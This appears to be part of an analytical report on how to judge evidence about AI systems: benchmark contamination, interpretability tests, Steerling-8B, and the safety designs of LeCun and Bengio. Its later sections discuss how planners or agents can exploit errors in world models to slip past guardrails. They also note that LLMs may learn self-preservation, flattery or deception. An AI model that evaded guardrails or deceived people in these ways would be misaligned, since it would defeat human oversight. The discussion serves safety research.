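According to the paper's text, AXIOM did at least as well as the baselines, BBF and DreamerV3, in every game, but the paper's table shows it behind both on Cross and Drive. AXIOM still had the highest average in six games, with very large leads in Gold and Hunt. It also has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

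Verses gives sensible reasons for making a new benchmark. Existing ones, such as the Atari games, have complicated images and rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them, and both can hide how fast an agent learns. Gameworld also lets researchers change one feature at a time. AXIOM carried on when they changed the objects' shapes halfway through a game, but it had to relearn how the objects behave when they changed the colors.

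Gameworld's games closely match AXIOM's built-in assumptions, which are that a scene consists of a few single-colored objects that move smoothly and occasionally interact. DreamerV3 and BBF have to learn all this from pixels, and they ran almost entirely on settings published for other benchmarks. AXIOM was therefore fairly likely to win even if active inference has no general advantage over neural networks. The results are good evidence for the narrower claim that an agent with the right built-in assumptions can learn a simple game very quickly.

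The paper's ablation also gives little evidence that active inference is the cause. When Verses removed the information term, average reward went up in eight of the ten games, although several of the differences were small. Seeking information lowers reward at first, so the term might help in longer games. Merging components mattered much more in some games. Without it, the score on Hunt fell from 206 to 48.

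The claim that AXIOM is interpretable depends on the same match between agent and games. Verses says that people can read the agent's variables as shape, color and position, and in Gameworld they can, because every object is a blob with those properties. They can also plot the places where AXIOM predicts a reward or a penalty. In a game with textured backgrounds and overlapping characters, the first part might split one character into several blobs, and the variables would then give the positions and colors of things a person wouldn't recognize as objects.

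A test on outside environments would address both issues. Atari is the obvious choice because other people designed the games and have spent years tuning agents for them. A loss there would show where AXIOM's assumptions fail, and a win would be strong evidence that the approach is useful more generally. Verses names Atari and Minecraft as future goals but says it would first need a way to learn the assumptions from data. As an easier option, outsiders could write ten more games that fit Gameworld's published description and test the finished agent on them once.

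### Sealed tests and blind contests

Keeping the test secret is the simplest protection against both contamination and overuse. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k when they announced it, and they kept back a few spare problems in case it leaked through the testing of commercial models. ARC Prize also withholds its semi-private tasks.

Another protection is to write the test after the model is finished. This rules out leakage into training, but good tests are hard to write. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that leading models could reproduce official solutions or exact wording from that popular programming benchmark. The company recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks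 are faulty. Some of the grading tests, for instance, checked for details that were missing from the instructions.

New tests also age quickly. The research group Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as a set of 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to limit contamination. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on 89 DeepSWE tasks fell by 16 points after small alterations to them.

The most persuasive test is a blind contest, in which the organizers choose the questions and no participant knows the answers. The best-known example is CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994 to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Laboratories tell the organizers about proteins whose structures they have worked out but not published, or will soon work out. Teams receive only each protein's amino acid sequence and submit a predicted shape by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the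 predictions with the laboratory results, without knowing which team made which prediction.

In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold scored far higher than any other entry at CASP, with a median of 92.4 out of 100. A score of about 90 is comparable to laboratory methods. Proteins from the same family have similar shapes, so a model can sometimes do well by copying the shape of a known relative, which is the non-independence problem in Kapoor and Narayanan's list. But CASP has a separate category for proteins with no usable relative among the known structures, and AlphaFold's median there was still 87. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, also used an AlphaFold prediction to work out a structure that Lupas's laboratory had failed to solve for about ten years.

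Many biologists accepted almost at once that AlphaFold was a breakthrough. DeepMind had not chosen the contest's proteins, scoring method or competitors, and it could not have hidden a bad result. AlphaFold's score would have been nearly impossible if the system did not work, so it was very strong evidence that it did. The contest did not show which part of AlphaFold was responsible for its performance, and it tested mainly single proteins rather than the complexes that many of them form in cells.

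CASP works because laboratories keep determining protein structures that nobody has published yet. Few fields have such a supply of unseen test data, but researchers can test forecasting models on events that haven't happened yet. For example, those who believe that a complex model predicts civil wars better than logistic regression could publish both models' forecasts for the next five years and later compare them with what happened.

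## Evidence that a system is interpretable

A test score describes what a system does, and even a blind contest cannot confirm an explanation of how the system does it. The bank's loan model was 91 percent accurate although its "steady income" factor mostly tracked postcodes. Claims about interpretability need separate tests, which can establish four things, in rising order of strength:

1. People find the explanation plausible. A loan officer would accept "steady income" as a reason.
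2. The explanation is faithful. The factor really measures income, and the model uses it.
3. Changing the named component changes the output as predicted.
4. The explanation helps people do a task, such as catching bad decisions, better than a simpler tool would.

Plausibility is the cheapest to demonstrate, and it says little about the other three.

### Explaining a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found spots of apparent brain activity. A scan covers thousands of small cubes of tissue. If each cube has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, 8,000 cubes will produce about eight false alarms. The apparent activity vanished once the researchers corrected for the number of cubes tested.

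Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI researchers make similar mistakes. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against an explicit alternative.

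The best-known check of this kind comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Julius Adebayo later co-founded Guide Labs. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. The researchers replaced a trained classifier's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. Some methods gave very different maps, as they should, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed until the randomization reached the lowest layers. These two methods were mostly tracing edges in the picture, which a simple edge detector can do without a classifier. In a second test, the researchers trained classifiers on shuffled labels, and some methods gave much the same maps as they did for classifiers trained on the correct labels.

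Interpretability methods for language models can also be checked by running them on randomized copies of the models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. An LLM then describes each feature from passages that activate it, and the description scores well if it predicts which other passages activate the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs trained on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies. In many settings, features from the randomized copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. One reason is that even a random network responds consistently to a given word, so a feature for that word is easy to find and describe.

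If a method scores equally well on trained and random models, a high score is almost no evidence that the method has found something the model learned. Giving different results for trained and random models is only a minimum requirement, because a program that turned a model's parameters into meaningless noise would also give a different result for every model.

### Interventions and simple baselines

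Another common test is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a concept off a model's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention, such as changing those numbers and checking whether the output changes.

If an explanation attributes 3 points of a word's score to a component, removing that component should lower the score by about 3. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, includes this test in its definition of faithfulness and requires the predicted and observed changes to agree within a stated tolerance. The definition also requires that the model has seen that kind of change in training. If researchers delete an input word by replacing it with zeros that the model has never seen,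 the output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the word mattered.

Even a successful intervention may work no better than a simpler one. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting and controlling 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. One baseline detects a concept using the difference between the model's average activity on texts with and without it. Its average AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.70 for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For control, an LLM judge rated outputs from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89 on average, while boosting the matching SAE feature scored 0.17.

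The SAEs lost even though the list of concepts came from descriptions of their own features. This was partly because of which features were chosen. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports that the features that respond to a concept are often not the ones that produce it, and that choosing features that produce it improves steering two- to threefold. That makes SAEs more competitive, but prompting requires no access to the model's internals.

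### Whether explanations help people

The largest careful test of the fourth kind used very simple models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw how it weighted each fact, while for others it was a black box.

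People who saw the weights of the model that used only two facts were better at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow those predictions any more closely when they were good. Seeing a model's weights also made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, such as an absurd price for an apartment with an unusual layout, probably because the extra numbers distracted them from the layout. This happened even though the models were linear, anyone could calculate their predictions by hand, and the explanations were perfectly faithful. Anyone who claims that an explanation of an LLM will help auditors catch errors therefore has to test it with auditors.

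### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

One way to get a faithful explanation is to build it into the computation. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predicts concepts that people have named and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

input → concepts → answer

A bird classifier might predict wing color and beak shape, then the species. A user who sees that it got the wing color wrong can correct it and get a new answer.

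The weak point is that a concept's value can carry information its name doesn't describe, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the bank's model reports a probability of "steady income". During training, it could learn to output 0.81 for steady earners in one postcode and 0.82 for those in another. A person reads both as "yes", but the model's next step can use the second decimal to identify the postcode.

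Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to give the probability that an image is a 4 and the probability that it is a 5, then used only those two numbers to tell odd digits from even ones in images that contained neither. The two numbers should have been useless, because the right answer to both questions was always no, but the predictions were well above chance. Changing the "is a 4" value would still change the output as predicted, even though the value carried information that its label didn't describe.

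Forcing everything through named concepts also reduces accuracy, because no list of concepts is complete. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng et al., 2026) distinguishes these strict bottlenecks from hybrids, which add a side channel for information the concepts miss. It still counts hybrids as interpretable by design, because changing a concept changes the output, but says their explanations match the computation less closely, in exchange for greater capability. Steerling-8B is a hybrid with two side channels.

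### How Steerling-8B works

Guide Labs first needed a list of concepts and a way to find them in text. An LLM, Mistral-Small-3.1, tagged 44 million short passages, producing 14 million different tags. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. The company dropped the incoherent groups, had the LLM name the rest, and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of text with these concepts.

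The labels are somewhat noisy. The LLM gave the smaller model's labels an average score of 2.94, on a scale where 2 means that a concept is weakly present and 3 means that it is moderately present.

Most of Steerling-8B is an ordinary transformer, except that it fills in blocks of 64 blank tokens instead of always writing from left to right. The concept module sits between the last layer and the output, where it splits the transformer's final list of numbers, *h*, into three parts:

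h = k + u + ε

Here *k* is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, *u* is a weighted sum of directions for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own, and ε is the residual. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for each token.

To score a possible output word *y*, the model multiplies *h* by a list of numbers for that word, W_y. Multiplication distributes over addition, so

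score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

and the first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. If a "football" concept contributes 3.6 to the score of "goal", setting the concept to zero lowers the score by exactly 3.6, as long as the other parts stay fixed.

### What the architecture guarantees

The three parts add up to *h* exactly because the residual is defined as *h* − *k* − *u*, and they would do so whatever *k* and *u* were. Someone could get an equally exact decomposition from any LLM by drawing 33,732 random directions, giving them arbitrary names and putting the remainder in a residual. An edit also has to hold the residual fixed, because recalculating it would cancel the edit. Evidence of interpretability therefore has to come from how much of *h* the named concepts account for and what they mean, both of which depend on training.

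Training pushes information into the concepts by randomly dropping the residual, penalizing overlap between named and unnamed concepts and, for much of the run, replacing the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels. This replacement, called teacher forcing, makes leakage harder because the correct labels have no extra decimal places that could encode other information.

The decomposition covers only the last step. It shows that "football" raised the score of "goal", but not why the transformer activated "football". The transformer still has about 96 percent of the model's parameters. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the entire model is understandable.

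Named concepts are also mostly topics, which limits what they can explain. Each concept has a fixed direction, so it always favors the same words in the same proportions. A concept for French cities would raise "Paris" and "Lyon" by the same relative amounts whether the question was about the capital or the city where the Rhône meets the Saône. The model has to use unnamed concepts or the residual to choose correctly between them, so the listed topics could look sensible even when the answer is wrong.

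Guide Labs also promises to trace outputs to the prompt and to the training data, but these guarantees are weaker. For the prompt, the method measures how the score changes as each word's numbers move gradually from those of a blank to the word's own. Steerling-8B was trained on blanks as well as words, which is an advantage over ordinary LLMs, but not on the mixtures in between. For the training data, Guide Labs wrote at the release in February 2026 that the model could trace an output to the data that "drove" it. Madsen and colleagues claim only to find similar passages, not influential ones. A small network translates Steerling-8B's numbers into a different model's format, and they then search an index produced by that model.

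### How much passes through named concepts

The main measure of how far the model relies on concepts is

share = (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

averaged over held-out text. It was 87.6 percent for the base model and 89.3 percent for the version that follows instructions. Both figures combine named and unnamed concepts, and Madsen and colleagues do not give one for named concepts alone.

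The missing figure could be almost anything, because the unnamed channel is trained to reproduce whatever the named concepts leave out. The combined share could therefore be high even if the named concepts did little. In a smaller trial model, giving the unnamed channel a larger table of directions raised the share from about 80 to 90 percent but made the model no more readable, since the named concepts matched their names only as well as before.

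Absolute values can also make the residual look less important than it is. Suppose named concepts add 5 to a word's score, unnamed concepts subtract 4 and the residual adds 1. The concepts' share of the absolute total is 90 percent, but the final score is 2, and half of that comes from the residual.

Guide Labs' ablation of the residual suggests that it matters little in the finished model, but again doesn't show how much the model relies on named concepts compared with unnamed ones. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had described a design without a residual, in which "every prediction must go through concepts". When the company trained a small model that way, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, was about 31 percent instead of 36, so Steerling-8B kept the residual.

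The unnamed concepts may still be readable, since people can inspect the words that each one favors, and Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents 50 of these concepts. But the same post criticizes after-the-fact methods because a model's activity can be split along infinitely many directions, and nothing determines which are right. This objection also applies to the unnamed channel. To save memory, its 101,196 directions are confined to 256 dimensions, so they overlap heavily, and many different combinations of them would give the same sum.

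The most useful missing experiment is to switch off the unnamed concepts and the residual together and measure how much the model can still do.

### What the names mean

The human study of concept names had two stages. In the first, nine people saw lists of words that are unusually common in passages labelled with a concept, and tried to name what the words had in common. The lists covered 100 concepts. In 55 percent of responses, the person found a recognizable concept, and in 17 percent the list looked incoherent. In the second stage, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from:

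| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| LLM | 3.98 |
| People in the first stage | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighboring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that the LLM names groups of words as well as people do. But it is evidence about Guide Labs' dictionary rather than Steerling-8B, because the names and word lists come from labelled text and would be the same if the model had never been trained. The study also tests only plausibility, since nobody had to predict the model's answers or find its mistakes.

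To check the trained model, Madsen and colleagues took the words that each named concept promotes most and asked an LLM, Mistral-Small-3.1, to rate how well they matched the name. The average was 3.77 out of 5 for the base model, a little below "mostly". The same LLM had written the tags, named the concepts and rated the labels, so a mistake about a subject could enter at every stage without lowering the score. The paper doesn't compare this score with that of a model trained on shuffled labels, which would show how high the score can be when the names mean nothing.

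One trial suggests that a model's labels can become less accurate without lowering its benchmark scores. When the researchers reduced teacher forcing to zero early in a small model's training, the match with the labels stalled at about 2.6, compared with 3.7 when they kept teacher forcing at one half. Ordinary performance was the same in both cases.

The model's error in detecting named concepts, 0.002, is less informative than it looks. It is low mainly because nearly all the concepts are absent from any given passage. By a rough calculation, with about eight labels per passage, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would also score about 0.002. The AUC of 96.2 percent that Guide Labs reported in February is much better evidence that the model can recognize its concepts.

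The second is an index of overlap between named and unnamed concepts, which rose from 1.55 in the base model to 2.86 after instruction training. It detects only linear relationships and cannot detect leakage inside a named concept. To use the paper's example, the index could be zero even if "sports" also carried information about gender.

There has been little outside scrutiny. *simulus shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that training a model to match labelled concepts might make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The arithmetic partly answers this objection, because an active concept does change the scores. But the label could still be incomplete, or the important choices could happen elsewhere. No independent group appears to have published a faithfulness test. Such a test is feasible, since the weights are public and Classmethod's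 *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running the model on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer.

### Steering compared with prompting

If concepts drive the output, boosting one should make the model write about it. The first full version of Steerling-8B often failed this test. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers boosted them. The model's training had not included such boosts, which is the same problem that Madsen and colleagues find in other researchers' interventions. The Steerling researchers then added four short training phases in which the model learned to respond to boosts.

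The tests used 72 concepts. An LLM judge gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the concept and one for quality. The combined score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
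| Steering, after the extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering produces more of the concept than prompting does, but the writing is worse. Overall, the two perform about equally well, and prompting might have done better than steering if the researchers had also retested it on the improved model. Steering did far better here than SAEs did in AxBench, although the tests differ. It may also be useful where prompts are not, for example to suppress a topic when a user is trying to bring it up. But these results do not show that the concept module gives better control than prompting.

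The extra training explicitly rewarded the model for using words associated with a boosted concept, so success on the test afterwards shows that the control works, but is weaker evidence that the model relies on the concept in the same way when nobody is boosting it.

### The cost of the concept module

Guide Labs' most ambitious claim is that interpretability reduces performance only slightly and improves with scale. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, about 11 percent below the 57.8 average of six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It beats LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B but is almost 16 points behind OLMo 2 7B. The instruction-following version is further behind, averaging 33.6 percent on six benchmarks, about a quarter below its five peers. The comparison of base models also leaves out two programming tests on which Steerling-8B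 scored 8.5 and 11.0 percent.

These comparisons don't show how much the concept module lowered performance, because the peer models had different data and training. Some of Steerling-8B's weakness came from mistakes unrelated to interpretability. Madsen and colleagues report that they blanked out too many words late in the first stage of training and included too little mathematics and code. A matched comparison would need an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the concept module, which they did not train.

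In smaller models trained with and without the module, the module increased prediction error modestly, and the increase did not appear to grow with model size. Part of the reason is that the module takes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4 percent at 8 billion. However, the largest models without the module were trained with about 10²⁰ operations, and Steerling-8B used about 760 times as many. The results make it less likely that the increase grows with scale, but they don't rule it out.

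The researchers also used the small concept models to predict Steerling-8B's error. Their forecast of 2.61 was much closer to the actual error of 2.72 than the 2.25 that a simple straight-line trend implied.

The claim that larger models become easier to understand rests on four measures, all of which improved with computing power in the small models. Two of them, the combined share and the detection error, have the weaknesses described above. For the third, the overlap index, the conclusion depends on the method of prediction. A formula based on compute alone predicted 2.16 for Steerling-8B, so the actual 1.55 looked better than expected. A formula that used model size and data separately, and that fitted the small models better, predicted 0.62, so the same result looked worse than expected. The fourth and most relevant measure, the match between concepts and their names, was slightly below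 both predictions. Overall, the measures did not collapse at 8 billion parameters, which is a useful result because they could have.

### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has tried a different way of building in interpretability. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every internal unit connects to nearly every unit in the next step, so the reasons for any output are spread across the network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Leo Gao and colleagues, describes small language models trained so that almost all of these connections are zero. The sparsest models keep about one in a thousand.

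The researchers gave the models simple tasks about Python code, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could do it with every other unit fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with similar prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to draw. One unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double quotes, and an attention step copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the string.

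The test is stricter than most of those for Steerling-8B because it checks the whole proposed mechanism. The circuit has to do the task alone, and the model has to fail when the researchers remove the circuit. No one supplied the concepts in advance. But the tasks are tiny, and the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of equal ability. The researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and size was also the main obstacle to interpreting KANs. Researchers can explain every step of a very small task in the sparse models, whereas in the much larger Steerling-8B they can explain the last step in terms of topics.

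### Building interpretability in or adding it later

Guide Labs argues that analysing finished models has problems beyond the failures of particular methods. Two equally accurate models can work differently inside, so even a faithful explanation of one may not apply to the other. SAEs trained on the same model with different random starting points also find different features. Madsen and colleagues argue that nothing in ordinary training pushes a model towards an internal structure that people can understand. They propose fixing the concepts before training, so that explanations of every version of the model use the same vocabulary.

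A shared vocabulary does not guarantee shared meanings. Two training runs could both produce a "sports" concept, but the concept could carry different hidden information in each. Defenders of after-the-fact methods can point out that these methods work on the models people already use, without reducing their capability. Interventions on ordinary models can be faithful too. Gao and colleagues accept this in their survey, but add that the results are so detailed that it is hard to combine them into an account of the model's overall behavior.

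The two approaches are therefore more similar than their advocates suggest. Building a concept into a model guarantees that the model uses it, whereas finding a concept with a probe does not. With either approach, researchers still have to test whether the concept matches its label, and they can use the same random controls, interventions and user studies.

Some researchers think that a complete explanation is the wrong goal. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that large models are complex systems, like weather or brains, and that nobody should expect to compress billions of parameters into a mechanism a person can follow. They prefer to study broad patterns of activity that correspond to concepts like honesty. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar position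 after years of trying to reverse-engineer models. They now choose problems that matter for safety and use whichever method works best, including simple ones.

Leo Gao replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that full understanding is still worth pursuing, and cited the sparse circuits as progress. A good argument for this view is that a detector may work on known examples of dishonesty but fail on a new kind, and someone who understood the mechanism would be more likely to know when it would fail. The pragmatists can answer that a partial tool available now is more useful than a complete one that may never work on a large model.

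They disagree about which research will prove useful, and present evidence cannot settle that. The disagreement matters less for judging a particular product, because a developer who claims only that a tool gives useful warnings can prove it by comparing the tool with simpler warning methods. A claim to explain every output requires evidence that the explanation leaves out nothing important, which Guide Labs has not yet provided for Steerling-8B's named concepts.

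## Evidence that a system is safer

Someone who understands a system's computations may catch a dangerous one, but a claim that the system is safer needs separate evidence that it causes less harm. Turing Award winners LeCun and Yoshua Bengio both think that training an LLM until it usually behaves well is too unreliable, and have proposed designs that are meant to be safer. LeCun wants AI agents to check every plan against built-in constraints before acting on it, and Bengio wants a system that only makes predictions and has no goals. As of late 2026, neither of their organizations appears to have published a test showing that its design causes less harm than an equally capable LLM.

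### LeCun's objective-driven AI

LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, describes an agent that plans by predicting the consequences of its actions. The agent first turns its sensor readings into a numerical summary of the situation, s₀. A world model W then predicts how an action *a* would change the summary:

sₜ₊₁ = W(sₜ, aₜ)

Repeating this step gives the predicted result of a whole sequence of *N* actions. The agent searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost:

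cost = T(s_N) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_N)

The task cost T measures how far the final state is from the goal, and the guardrail cost G penalizes dangerous states along the way.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from a table where a child is playing. The task cost is high until the robot holds the cup, and the guardrail cost is high whenever its arm moves fast near a person. The robot predicts that the direct path would pass close to the child, so it takes a longer one. An LLM trained on examples of careful behavior might do the same, but only if its training carries over to this situation. The robot's planner calculates the guardrail cost every time it plans, and engineers can add a new guardrail without retraining the world model. In the 2024 lecture at Harvard, LeCun described the aim as safety "By design, not by fine-tuning".

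A guardrail can be either a cost that the agent weighs against the task cost or a strict limit that it must not break. If a direct but risky path lowers the task cost by 10 and raises the guardrail cost by 4, an agent that minimizes the total will take it. A strict limit would rule the path out, but then the agent needs a safe fallback for when every plan breaks a limit. LeCun's diagrams show guardrails as costs, while AMI Labs writes that its agents will plan "subject to safety guardrails", which could mean either.

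Even a strict limit applies only to what the agent predicts. If the agent considers 10,000 dangerous plans and its world model mistakes one in 1,000 for safe, about ten will pass the guardrail. If risky plans tend to be quicker, the agent may well choose one of those ten. A more thorough search finds more of these mistakes, so the world model may be much less accurate on the plans the agent selects than on ordinary situations. AMI Labs also wants its models' abstract summaries to leave out unpredictable details, but some of these details matter for safety, such as where a toddler will step next.

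Researchers have built world models and used them to plan. LeCun's lecture presents robot planning with DINO-WM and with V-JEPA 2, which learned from a million hours of video, and planning results for a newer model, LeWorldModel. But its diagram of DINO-WM planning contains only one cost function, the distance between the predicted state and the target, and the lecture reports no test of whether guardrails prevent harm. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that AMI Labs has $1.03 billion in funding, and that preprints from LeCun's circle in May showed that current models are brittle. In September, the company's Michael Rabbat said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

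*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an analysis of LeCun's earlier design, points out that he left the guardrail terms unspecified, but adds that explicit plans would be much easier to interpret if people could understand the world model's internal states. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun answers safety worries by comparing AI to airplanes, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. The comparison is reasonable, but airplanes became safe through decades of tests and accident investigations as well as good design, and objective-driven AI has no such record yet.

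### Bengio's Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. To build it, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, with $40 million from donors (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). Bengio worries that ordinary training gives LLMs goals nobody intended. Imitating human text may teach them human drives such as self-preservation, and rewards for answers people like may teach them to flatter or deceive.

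The Scientist AI changes both the data and the training. Its data records each sentence from the internet as a claim made by a particular source. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with statements that the Earth is flat. An ordinary LLM would learn to repeat them, while the Scientist AI would learn that many people write this and would separately estimate whether it is true. Developers would then ask the system what is true rather than what a person would say.

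The change to training is called consequence invariance. The training program adjusts the predictor only according to how well it explains a fixed set of data, not according to what happened after someone used its predictions. For example, a system that forecasts bank runs and learns from whether its published forecasts come true could score well by publishing a forecast that frightens customers into starting a run. Training only on old records does not reward this.

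Finally, a guardrail uses the predictor to decide whether to release an answer. It calculates

increase = logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld)

where logit means the logarithm of the odds. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, the increase is about 1.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold the answer. LawZero also wants to use the predictor to check the proposed actions of other companies' AI agents and block the harmful ones.

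### What the Scientist AI theorem proves

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with withholding every answer. Their theorem is

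P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group of randomly initialized networks whose predictions are equally far from the ideal ones. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C were a trillion instead, the upper bound on that probability would be 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

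The proof is short because the theorem assumes that C exists. The theorem's value as evidence of safety depends on the size of the two numbers, and Bengio and colleagues concede that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal favoring dangerous networks over harmless ones with similar scores.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, it would have to approve about 100 dangerous messages to each. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that this figure is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

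But a neural network's errors are often far from independent. A predictor that wrongly learned that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless could approve all 10,000 messages because of that one mistake. If 1 percent of predictors made the mistake, R could be about 1 percent. A commenter on LessWrong's page about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly objected that something equivalent to a persistent goal could arise wherever a system's picture of the world is wrong. The theorem covers such cases in principle, but the argument that they are rare doesn't apply to them.

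The theorem also measures danger by the ideal prediction from the available data, and that prediction may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem does not establish whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards. Checking each answer separately also does not limit the total harm. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of the same harm by 0.01, and the increases added up, every answer would stay below a threshold of 0.5, but together they would multiply the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore list safety over a whole period of use as a further assumption. They leave out deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

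Researchers could test this proposal by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. If they found many, they could reject the claim that R is small. Finding none would not confirm the claim, because the dangerous predictors might be too rare or too well hidden for the search to find.

No trained Scientist AI appears to be available for such a test. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as "currently underway". They said one important step, getting accurate answers about what would happen if the system gave a different prediction, was an open problem. In November, LawZero's research page listed three papers, and the only experiments described there tested whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity.

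### Objections to a system without goals

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, raises three objections. Someone who asked the system how to cure cancer might get a plan that includes building a dangerous agent. A system that cannot act cannot learn causes, because correlations alone do not reveal them. Laboratories that let their systems explore will always be ahead of those that don't.

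The objection about causes is too strong, because the training data can include experiments that other people carried out. A commenter under the post adds that causes generally come before effects. But a system that cannot choose its own experiments will probably learn more slowly in new fields. The cancer objection shows that safety depends heavily on the guardrail, which has to detect that releasing the plan would be dangerous.

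The worry about competition has already changed the proposal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Bengio said that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agentic version of the Scientist AI. A program can turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the action most likely to achieve a user's goal safely. Bengio acknowledged that if a clever agent and a guardrail are trained separately, the agent could find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. A planner has the same problem with errors in its world model. Bengio proposes that the predictor estimate how reliable each answer is and reject questions it cannot answer reliably. That will work only if the estimates are accurate for the unusual actions that a search turns up.

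### Comparing safety at equal capability

A weak system causes little harm whatever its design. Suppose two household robots attempt the same 10,000 jobs. The old design completes 9,000 and breaks something in 90 of them. The new design completes only the 2,000 easiest and breaks something in 10 of them. Its developers could truthfully advertise one-ninth as many breakages, but the old robot also breaks something in 10 of those 2,000 jobs, so the results don't suggest that the new design is safer at any job it can do.

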